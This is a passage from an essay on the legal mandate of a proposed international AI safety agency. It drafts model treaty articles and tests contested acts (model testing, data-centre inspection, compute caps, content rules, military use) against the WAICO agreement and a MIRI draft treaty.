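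Recent American complaints about the Bank rely on its purpose rather than on the ban on political interference. In 2025 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "mission creep" had knocked the World Bank and the IMF off course, as Botros reported in *Scott Bessent says the World Bank and IMF need a total overhaul*. In *Secretary Bessent IMFC-DC Statement*, from April 2026, Bessent urged the Bank to drop its target of devoting 45 per cent of its finance to climate, arguing that the target took it away from its "core mission". A claim that the target broke the ban would have been weak, since paying for a flood barrier does not interfere in a borrower's politics. But "core mission" is also an elastic phrase, since the same statement asked the Bank to do more on natural gas and critical minerals, which, like climate, are not in its list of purposes.

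In June 2026 the World Bank retired the target, extended the rest of its climate plan and announced an independent evaluation (World Bank, 2026). According to the World Resources Institute's *World Bank Extends Climate Change Action Plan* (2026), the United States and a few other countries, including Russia and Saudi Arabia, had demanded this, while nearly 100 countries resisted. The Bank may still lend for climate projects, so the complaint changed its priorities but not its legal powers.

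### An exclusion clause for the AI agency

The Bank's ban is hard to enforce partly because it applies to the motives behind a decision. Shihata conceded that the Bank's lawyers knew of no legal remedy against a Director who votes for political reasons without stating them. A rule against entering military bases is easier to apply, because people can see whether inspectors went in.

Qualifying words can also weaken an exclusion. The IAEA Statute forbids the agency to attach political, economic or military conditions to its assistance, but only if they are "incompatible with the provisions of this Statute". The IAEA may therefore impose any condition that the rest of the Statute allows.

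> **Article 5: Exclusions**
>
> 1. The Agency shall not:
>    (a) enter a military site, or require information about a model that only a member's armed forces use;
>    (b) set rules on the political opinions that a model's output may contain; or
>    (c) decide whether a state has used force lawfully.
> 2. This Article prevails over Articles 2, 3 and 4. No organ may use its own practice to set it aside.

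The Institute of International Law's presumption in favour of generally agreed interpretations does not apply where the founding treaty rules it out. Paragraph 2 uses this exception, but it cannot stop the members from unanimously agreeing on a new meaning, as the EU states did with the euro.

Paragraph 1(a) would probably fail first, because a government could move a company's computers onto a military base and refuse entry. The word "only" would still let the agency request information about models with civilian users, but its inspectors could not enter the base. The exclusion also covers military models that could cause mass deaths. Drafters may have to accept this to persuade military powers to join. States likewise limited a draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* of its AI panel to non-military AI.

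Paragraph 1(b) could fail as the World Bank's ban did. Suppose the agency sets a standard requiring models to refuse to help extremists recruit people for a massacre. A member might call this a rule on political opinions, and the agency would answer that it is preventing mass killing. The panel described below would have to decide whether the link to mass killing is real.

### Inside or outside the UN system

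An AI agency that became a UN specialized agency would also be confined to its own sector. The International Court of Justice inferred this limit from the UN system in 1996 and applied it to the WHO.

Specialized agencies can still negotiate for independence. The World Bank is a specialized agency, but its 1947 agreement with the UN describes it as an "independent international organization". In the same agreement, the UN accepted that it would be sound policy not to make recommendations on particular loans. This helped the Bank resist the General Assembly's requests over South Africa and Portugal.

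The IAEA is not a specialized agency. Its looser link to the UN is set out in *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959). The UN recognizes it as an autonomous organization "under the aegis of the United Nations" and as the agency responsible for the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The negotiators deleted "primarily" from a draft that had called it "primarily responsible", but they recorded only that the IAEA would have "the leading position", not that it would be the only body in the field. The agreement also reserves the UN's own rights and responsibilities in the field. The IAEA reports to the General Assembly every year and must tell the Security Council when a state breaks its safeguards obligations.

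| | Specialized agency | Related body, such as the IAEA | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the UN | An agreement under which the UN coordinates its work | A separate agreement that recognizes its autonomy | None |
| Limit based on the UN system | Applies | Probably applies in a weaker form, because the agreement reserves the UN's responsibilities | Does not apply directly, though the principle of speciality still does |
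| Advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice | Yes, if the General Assembly authorizes them | Yes, if the General Assembly authorizes them | No right to ask |

An agency independent of the UN is not subject to UN coordination, but its members are still bound by the UN Charter. Under Article 103, their Charter obligations prevail over their obligations under other treaties, so a binding Security Council decision could override their duties to the agency.

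An AI agency would work alongside many existing bodies. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) came from a working group of more than 40 UN entities, led jointly by the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The white paper favours a network of existing bodies and warns that AI is more decentralized than aviation, shipping or nuclear energy. The UN's AI panel would be the body most similar to the agency. Under the draft terms, the panel's 40 experts summarize existing research in a "non-prescriptive" annual report. The agency would test models itself and set standards, so the two could work on the same dangers without duplicating each other's work.

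The IAEA's position seems the best model for a body that may order a halt to training, because it offers a route to the Security Council without placing the agency under close UN coordination. Drafters should not, however, copy the limit in its agreement that prevents the IAEA from asking the Court about its relations with the UN or the specialized agencies. An AI agency would probably need advice on those relations.

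> **Article 6: Other organizations**
>
> 1. The Agency shall seek an agreement with the United Nations that protects the Agency's independence and lets the Agency ask the International Court of Justice where its competence ends and another organization's begins.
> 2. The Agency shall report to the General Assembly every year, and to the Security Council if a member disobeys an order under Article 3(3).
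> 3. The Agency may deal with the safety of covered models in any sector. Before it sets a standard for one sector, it shall consult the organization responsible for that sector.
> 4. Members may raise any question about AI in other organizations.

The UN could refuse the terms in paragraph 1, and the agency would then have no route to the Court. Reporting a member under paragraph 2 may achieve nothing if that member has a veto, as do the United States and China, where leading AI developers are based. Paragraph 3 requires consultation but not agreement. If the agency and the aviation organization set conflicting rules for a model that helps direct air traffic, this article gives neither rule priority.

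### An arbiter for disputes over powers

The World Bank lets its members' representatives settle such disputes. The Executive Directors decide what the Articles mean, and any member can ask the Board of Governors to review the decision. Shihata told the Directors that they could not correctly interpret a ban on political activity as permission for it, but no outside judge could have corrected them if they had done so. This arrangement is quick and inexpensive, and it works well for minor questions, but on serious ones it lets the majority that voted for an act also decide whether the act was lawful.

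A legal adviser can slow a majority but cannot stop it. In January 2006, on his last day in office, the Bank's General Counsel, Roberto Dañino, circulated an opinion that allowed the Bank to consider any human right with economic relevance. Alston reports that Leroy later wrote that nobody had presented the opinion to the Directors and that it was not Bank policy. Alston also complains that the Bank's lawyers found convincing reasons for work that its managers already wanted to do. Advisers whose jobs depend on the organization will always face that suspicion, even when their advice is sound.

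Courts are more independent. Under Article XVII of the IAEA's Statute, reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law, disputes over the Statute's meaning go to the International Court of Justice if negotiation fails and the parties choose no other method. The IAEA itself cannot be a party before the Court. Its agreement on privileges and immunities, printed in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975)), therefore requires a request for an advisory opinion if the IAEA and a member disagree about that agreement and choose no other method. Drafters can add that both sides must accept the opinion as decisive.

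The main drawback is delay. The ILO waited two and a half years for an answer on the right to strike, and by then an AI developer would have replaced the disputed model several times. Arbitrators can work faster, and a treaty can let companies appear before them.

Drafters also need to decide whether a challenged act stays in force while the case is pending. In the 2026 seabed dispute, the judges let the inquiry continue but required the Authority to treat the company fairly. A sensible general rule is to prevent the harm that could not be undone later. An emergency halt on releasing a dangerous model should stay in force during the case, because no ruling can recall a model once anyone can download it. The agency should withhold a public accusation until the case is decided, because a later correction rarely repairs a reputation.

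> **Article 7: Disputes over the Agency's powers**
>
> 1. A member, or a developer directly affected by an act of the Agency, may within 30 days ask three arbitrators to decide whether the Agency had the power to act.
> 2. Each side shall appoint one arbitrator within five days, and those two shall choose the third within five more days. The President of the International Court of Justice shall fill any vacancy.
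> 3. The arbitrators shall rule within 90 days of their appointment, or within 21 days if the case concerns an order under Article 3(3).
> 4. The act remains in force during the case unless the arbitrators suspend it. They may not suspend an order under Article 3(3). The Council may not publish a disputed finding under Article 3(4) before the arbitrators rule.
> 5. The ruling binds the Agency and its members. An act beyond the Agency's powers has no legal effect from the day the Agency adopted it.

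Developers could abuse paragraph 4 by challenging every finding to delay its publication for about three months. The treaty could discourage this by making the loser pay the costs. Paragraph 3 carries the opposite risk of too little scrutiny, since three lawyers with 21 days to study a technical emergency may simply trust the agency's scientists. Paragraph 5 does not specify who pays if an unlawful halt causes a company large losses. Full compensation could bankrupt the agency or make the Council afraid to act, but without any compensation the company would bear the cost of the agency's mistake. Negotiators would probably settle on a capped fund.

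### Amendment, review and expiry

A difficult amendment rule protects the text of a mandate. To amend the World Bank's Articles, the Board of Governors must approve the change, and then 60 per cent of the members, holding 85 per cent of the votes, must accept it. The United States holds about 16 per cent of the votes, according to Argus Media, so it can block an amendment alone.

Those who want change then turn to interpretation. Shihata wrote that a proper distinction between economic and political governance might make an amendment unnecessary for the members who cared about governance. Supporters of the OPCW's 2018 decision had a similar reason to rely on the existing text. In 2021 the Institute of International Law said that proper use of amendment procedures keeps founding treaties coherent, but also that some organizations owe highly significant activities to evolutive interpretation.

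Members may not amend a treaty even when the threshold for doing so is lower. The IAEA's General Conference can approve an amendment by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, before it goes to governments for ratification. Yet the three amendments that the IAEA lists, in force since 1963, 1973 and 1989, all concerned the make-up of its Board. When the agency needed wider inspection powers, it negotiated the Additional Protocol instead of amending its statute, probably because governments accept intrusive inspections more readily if each can decide for itself whether to join.

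Drafters can combine the two methods. Under the 1940s constitution of the International Refugee Organization, members could collectively change how the organization operated, but an amendment that created new obligations bound only the members that accepted it.

Technical details need a faster amendment procedure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can change parts of the annexes without ratification if the change is only administrative or technical. A change that the Executive Council recommends takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days, in which case the Conference decides. In 2019 members used this procedure to add Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals. An AI treaty needs a similar procedure, because any measure of which models are dangerous will soon be out of date.

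An agency keeps its power after an inconclusive review, but loses it on an expiry date unless enough members vote to renew it. Opponents therefore gain influence as expiry approaches. The World Bank's climate plan was due to end on 30 June 2026, which probably gave more influence to the governments that wanted the target removed. The Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria ended because Russia could veto its renewal. But states can repeatedly renew a body they find useful, as they did with the Danube Commission.

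> **Article 8: Change and review**
>
> 1. The Assembly may adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote of all members. The amendment binds every member once two-thirds have ratified it. An amendment that adds a power over members or private persons, or narrows Article 5, however, binds only the members that ratify it.
> 2. The Annex defines covered models by the computing power used to train them and by their tested abilities. The Council may change the Annex by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect after 90 days unless one-third of the members object.
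> 3. The Assembly shall review this treaty every five years.
> 4. The power in Article 3(3) ends after ten years unless a majority of all members votes to renew it.

The last sentence of paragraph 1 could produce the same gaps as the Additional Protocol. If the country with the largest developers refuses a new inspection power, the agency will have that power mainly in countries where it matters less. Making the amendment bind every member would formally close the gap, but that country might then withdraw.

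The mandate could most easily grow through paragraph 2, without many people noticing. If the Council cut the computing threshold to a tenth of its current level, the agency could gain authority over many more developers, although the wording of its functions and powers would stay the same. The arbitrators could strike out models with no plausible link to mass-casualty harm, but only if someone brought a case. Under the objection rule, one-third of the members could also keep an old threshold in the Annex while developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power.

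Paragraph 3 may produce only a report that nobody acts on. Paragraph 4 puts more pressure on members, and it applies only to the power to halt training, so a failed vote would not close the agency. Its weakness is that if the first ten years pass without a disaster, some governments will conclude that the agency no longer needs the power, even if the power helped prevent one.

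## Checking an AI agency's treaty against contested acts

Negotiators can find weak points in a mandate before they sign it by checking it against acts that members are likely to dispute. The questions to ask about each act come from the court opinions, and their order matters because starting with the treaty's text makes it harder to overlook a clause that forbids the act. An agency's supporters tend to start from its purpose instead, reasoning that a body founded to make AI safe must be able to test models.

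### Seven questions, in order

The check needs an exact description of the act. "Testing a model" could mean testing one that a company has offered or one that it has been forced to hand over. A treaty may well allow voluntary tests but not compulsory ones.

1. Does an article expressly grant the power, and if so, to which organ and over whom?
2. Does another article exclude the act or its whole subject?
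3. If there is no express grant, does the act serve a function that the treaty states?
4. Is the act necessary for that function?
5. Does the subject belong to another organization, such as the UN?
6. Have the members accepted acts of this kind before?
7. Who would decide if a member objected?

An exclusion normally ends the check. If there is an express grant and no exclusion, questions 3 and 4 need no answer. Otherwise, their answers depend on how the treaty is read. Judge Hackworth's strict reading of 1949 requires the act to support an express power, while the majority's functional reading that year allows it to support a stated function instead. The 1996 WHO opinion shows that even a functional reading can end in a refusal.

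If the act compels someone and no article grants the power, it is safest to treat the act as outside the mandate. This cautious working rule is inferred from the opinions of 1949 and 1954, and no court has laid it down.

Questions 5 and 6 seldom decide a case, though they can when it is close. Question 7 may matter more than all the others combined, because whoever decides the case can choose between the readings of the treaty.

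This section applies two very different AI treaties, a signed agreement and a published draft, to five acts: testing a model before its developer releases it, inspecting a data centre, capping the computing power used in training, setting rules on what AI systems may produce, and ruling on whether an army used AI lawfully. No court has interpreted either treaty. In the tables, "text" marks an answer that follows directly from an article, and "inference" marks one that depends on applying the court opinions.

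### What the WAICO agreement provides

Twenty-nine states signed the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). More states, including Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, signed at the end of July (*Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, Fudan University, 2026).

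China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China was the first state to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so it still needed two more.

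Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has described the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way that makes it available to all;
- to expand cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI;
- to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI;
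- to address the risks of AI collectively and promote safe, ethical and trustworthy AI.

Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. It is to match supply and demand for AI among its members, help them build capacity, and encourage scientific cooperation and open-source development. It is also to "align and coordinate" the members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The remaining functions are to promote global AI governance, in step with the UN's work, and to cooperate with other organizations.

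WAICO's two main organs are a Secretariat and a Council, in which the members take decisions. The Council may set up further bodies as necessary.

None of these functions gives the organization power over a company or a government. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, describes one of them a little more strongly, as "harmonizing technical standards". But a common standard binds nobody unless the treaty obliges members to follow it.

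Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO could adopt legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, but his own account of the articles gives this little support. A Council that takes decisions can direct its Secretariat and settle its budget, but the treaty would need much clearer wording to oblige members to change their national laws.

### The five acts under the WAICO agreement

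Suppose a company invites WAICO to test a model before release. On the strict reading, WAICO has no express power that the test would support. On the functional reading, the test could serve scientific cooperation or the work on technical standards, but it would be hard to show that the test is necessary, because members could run such tests in their own laboratories and let WAICO compare the results.

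The finance clause helps somewhat. Article 9 lets WAICO earn "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it may sell services. A test that a member paid for could be such a project. WAICO may also accept money from corporations if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. The latter condition would matter if a developer offered to pay for tests of its own model.

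Even under Seyersted's theory of inherent powers, WAICO could not make a company hand over a model, and it could not send inspectors into a data centre without an invitation.

WAICO could not impose a cap on training compute, but it might recommend one as part of coordinating governance rules. Opponents would point out that most of its purposes concern developing AI and spreading access to it, which a cap would hold back. Supporters would cite its purpose of addressing risks. The recommendation would probably survive the objection because every member would be free to ignore it.

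Rules on AI content fit WAICO's mandate best. WAICO could, for example, help members reconcile their existing rules on labelling AI-generated video, because that is what aligning governance rules means. It is less certain whether it could write its own rules. A strict reading would let WAICO align only the rules members already have, while a functional reading would also let it draft a common text, since members can hardly converge without one.

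The civilian limit bars WAICO from judging military uses of AI. Magliveras notes that the limit appears in Article 3 but not in Article 2, so a member might argue that the purpose of addressing AI risks covers military risks. The argument should fail, because WAICO pursues its purposes through the functions in Article 3, and an implied power cannot override a limit in the treaty's text.

The limit may also exclude more than the WHO's constitution did in 1996. The WHO could still study how nuclear weapons affect health. WAICO could study the harm that an army's AI system does to civilians only if "civilian" in that limit refers to the victims, but it more naturally refers to the AI.

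The division of work at the UN supports the same conclusion. A draft of the United Nations resolution on its AI panel also limits the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, to the non-military domain, and the General Assembly deals with military AI in separate resolutions. Neither the panel nor the dialogue would be a reason for WAICO to stay out of civilian standards, since under the agreement WAICO is to work towards convergence with the UN.

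| Act | Strict reading | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | No (inference) | Perhaps, if the developer agrees (inference) |
| Inspect a data centre | No (inference) | Only by invitation (inference) |
| Cap training compute | No (inference) | May recommend a cap but not impose one (inference) |
| Set rules on AI content | May help members align their own rules (text) | May also draft non-binding rules (inference) |
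| Rule on military use | No (text) | No (text) |

Magliveras paraphrases most of the articles, so their exact wording could change the closer answers, especially on testing and content.

### How few votes could settle WAICO's mandate

WAICO has no practice yet that could widen or narrow these answers. China's spokesperson said in November that the organization would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for countries of the Global South. That fits the narrow reading, but a statement by one founder does not establish what all the members agreed.

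Magliveras mentions no court or arbiter in the agreement. If there is none, the Council will interpret its own mandate. Under Article 7, two-thirds of the members must be present, and they must try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide.

| Members | Must be present | Votes needed if all of them vote | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
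| 29 | 20 | 14 | 48% |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 47% |

Once all 38 founding states have ratified, 18 of them, a minority of the membership, could therefore decide how the mandate is interpreted. Magliveras writes that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, and a single vote with three. But 13 out of 20 is only 65 per cent and one out of two is only half, so both fall short of the required majority. His figures would work if a member that was present abstained, because many organizations do not count an abstention as voting. WAICO's rules of procedure will have to settle whether abstentions count.

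A decision by 18 votes to 8 would be valid under Article 7 but poor evidence of the general agreement that the Institute of International Law asks for. An outvoted member could keep protesting and could leave after a year's notice.

If only three states have ratified in the early months, two of them can adopt a broad reading of the mandate before the other 35 have a vote. States that join later could object to the established practice, but they would have to do so promptly, since silence might count as acceptance. A signatory that cares about the limits of the mandate therefore has a reason to ratify early.

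### A draft treaty with strong powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a far more coercive text, published by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It aims to stop anyone from building an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues offer the draft as an illustration for governments to negotiate over, and they describe its numbers as guesses.

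The draft has two organs. The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and it acts by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General, runs the system from day to day, but either Council member can veto its decisions. Between them, the organs and the members have these powers:

- Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the calculations involved. For further training of an existing model the limit is 10²³. Any run above 10²² needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The technical body "can issue an order to pause a training run or class of training runs".
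- Article V requires owners to keep any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Under Article VII, members accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" there.
- Article X allows challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours.
- Article XIII says that the technical body "may require evaluations and other tests" of models that come out of declared training runs.
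- Article XII lets members take "Protective Actions" as a last resort against a state that is trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotage by computer and military attacks on AI hardware.

Most of the five acts thus pass at the first question. The check is still worth finishing, because the draft's express powers have gaps.

### The five acts under the MIRI draft

The testing power does not cover every model. Developers need not declare a training run below 10²² FLOP, so the technical body has no express right to test the resulting model. It also has no express right to test a model that existed before the treaty, unless the developer trains that model further in a declared run.

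The draft also has no provision for blocking the release of a model that does badly. A functional reader could argue that such a power is essential to keeping superintelligence out of the world, but the order would compel a developer, and the omission looks deliberate. The drafters expressly gave the technical body a power to pause training but none over release. Scher and colleagues explain that their framework concentrates on preventing dangerous training, and that controls on running finished models would have to be more invasive.

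Inspection has firmer support, but the United States or China could block a challenge inspection of itself, because the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus and no clause requires a member to recuse itself when its own territory is at issue. The inspected state also has a say over who is on the team. The draft compensates for these weaknesses with routine monitoring at declared facilities and independent compliance checks by the two powers' own intelligence agencies.

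The power to cap compute is the clearest grant in the draft and the easiest to stretch. The Director-General can change the thresholds immediately "in the case where inaction poses a security risk". The change lasts 30 days, after which the Executive Council has to approve it. The draft sets no minimum, so a Director-General could lower the thresholds far enough to stop work at university laboratories.

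A developer that exceeded the cap could not easily argue that its model was harmless. Under Article II, development that breaks the Article IV limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption settles the questions of function and necessity in advance. Article IV allows exemptions for activities the Director-General considers safe, so a company that wanted to train a very large medical model would have to ask the technical body for one.

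The neighbouring rules on research contain a drafting slip. Article VIII lets the technical body redefine which research is restricted, "in accordance with the process described in Article III". But the general process in Article III covers changes needed for Articles IV to VII, IX and X, and omits Article VIII. Only the 30-day emergency procedure mentions research. A member could therefore argue that the technical body has no permanent power to redefine restricted research. The better reading is that it does, since Article VIII would otherwise mean very little, but adding Article VIII to the list in Article III would avoid the dispute.

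No article grants a power over AI content in general. The technical body can add to the definition of "dangerous AI activities", which "may be elaborated and modified through the operation of the Agreement", but only activities that substantially raise the risk of superintelligence. A faked election video does not meet that test, though a chatbot that explains a banned training method might, and Article VIII already forbids members to share prohibited research. On a functional reading, the technical body could probably require models to refuse to explain such methods.

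The draft has no exemption for armed forces, so the Executive Council could find that a military AI training run broke the treaty. At sensitive sites, Article VII provides for "less extensive physical access for foreign inspectors". But an army's use of an existing system to choose targets does not bring superintelligence closer, and the draft gives nobody the task of judging it.

However, the Executive Council reviews every Protective Action and may find that a strike on a data centre was unnecessary or disproportionate. The question about other organizations is serious here because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Article 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disagreed about how far ahead of an attack a state may act. It would be unusual to treat training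 a model as an armed attack. Since obligations under the Charter prevail over other treaties, the Executive Council's approval could not make an unlawful strike lawful, especially one against a state that never joined the treaty.

| Act | Strict reading | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Yes, after a declared training run (text), but no power to block release (inference) | The same, though the case for blocking release is a little better (inference) |
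| Inspect a data centre | Yes (text) | Yes (text) |
| Cap training compute | Yes (text) | Yes (text) |
| Set rules on AI content | Probably not (inference) | Only to stop models from spreading banned research (inference) |
| Rule on military use | Only on military AI development and on Protective Actions (text) | The same, since using existing military AI is outside the purpose (inference) |

The two readings rarely give different answers here, because the drafters wrote down nearly every power they wanted. The choice of reading changes most of the answers under the WAICO agreement, whose drafters wrote down almost none of the powers they wanted.

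### Two governments as judge and legislator

The MIRI draft sends disputes to the Executive Council, which can find that the United States has violated the treaty only if the United States agrees. If the Council deadlocks, Article XII still lets a single member take Protective Actions on "credible evidence", subject to review by the same Council. A state that cannot obtain a ruling might therefore turn to sabotage or force. Scher and colleagues hope that deadlines of hours and days will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but these deadlines are little help if the United States can veto the result.

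The amendment rule further weakens the limits of the mandate. The Executive Council may revise the treaty "as necessary to ensure its purposes are achieved", and an amendment takes effect once the Council's members agree. Other members may make suggestions, but the Council may reject them. The United States and China could thus add rules on AI content without anyone else's consent. A member that disliked the change could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger groups of AI chips.

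Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement because it reflects where power over AI lies, and they argue that requiring consensus makes the treaty hard to weaken. It also makes the treaty somewhat hard to expand, since the United States and China are rivals and each will hesitate to create a power that the other could use against it. This protects both countries well, but the principle of speciality offers every other member little protection, because the founders agreed in advance to let two governments change what the organization is for.

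### The same acts under the model clauses

The treaty of the hypothetical agency from the earlier sections falls between the two texts. Its Articles 1 to 8 grant the agency some coercive powers, exclude all others and send disputes to arbitrators.

| Act | Answer under the model clauses | Main articles |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Yes for a covered model, if the Agency gets access in time | 2(1)(a), 3(1) |
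| Inspect a data centre | Yes, if a developer trains or keeps a covered model there, but never at a military site | 3(2), 5(1)(a) |
| Cap training compute | Only a halt of up to 90 days in an emergency | 3(3), 4(2) |
| Set rules on AI content | Only standards that prevent mass-casualty harm, and none on political opinions | 1, 2(1)(b), 5(1)(b) |
| Rule on military use | No | 5(1)(c) |

The strict and functional readings differ less here because Article 4 settles the arguments over voluntary tests and forced entry in advance. WAICO's members could remove much of their own uncertainty with a similar clause.

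The check also exposes faults in the model clauses. Testing before release is the most serious. Article 3(1) gives a member at least 30 days to reply to a request for access, and nothing stops the developer from releasing the model in the meantime. The Council can halt a release only if an assessment shows a serious and immediate risk, but without access the Agency may be unable to make the assessment. Nor can it claim an implied power to make developers wait, because Article 4(2) rules that out. The treaty needs another sentence:

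> Each member shall ensure that a developer gives the Agency access to a covered model at least 60 days before releasing it.

The two-month period would delay every covered model, including the harmless ones, and lead some developers to move to countries outside the treaty. A shorter period would reduce both problems but leave the Agency's staff less time to find a hidden danger.

Inspection has a similar gap. The owner of a data centre can deny that it holds a covered model, and inspectors may have to enter to find out. The MIRI draft avoids this problem because its duty to accept monitoring depends on the number and power of the chips, which are easier to verify than what the chips are doing. The model treaty could likewise extend Article 3(2) to any place with more computing capacity than the Annex allows. Inspectors would then also enter data centres unrelated to advanced AI, and the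 owners would object.

Article 3(2) also prevents the Agency from inspecting anything until it has adopted a standard, because the article allows entry only "to verify compliance with the Agency's standards".

It is unclear whether those standards are binding. Article 2 lets the Agency set them and verify that members and developers meet them, but no article obliges anyone to comply. The Council may publish a finding that a developer has broken the treaty, but a developer that ignored a standard could reply that it had not. Drafters could require members to enforce the standards, but the Agency could then present a permanent cap on training compute as a safety standard, and the cap would be binding. Negotiators who want binding standards without a permanent cap would need Article 5 to rule out such a cap.

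Without such a change, the Council might try to create a cap by repeatedly renewing its 90-day halt. The text does not forbid a second order, but the sounder reading is that each order needs a fresh assessment showing a serious and immediate risk, so the Council could not extend a ban indefinitely on an old finding. A developer or member that disagreed with a renewal could challenge it before the arbitrators and should have an answer within about a month.
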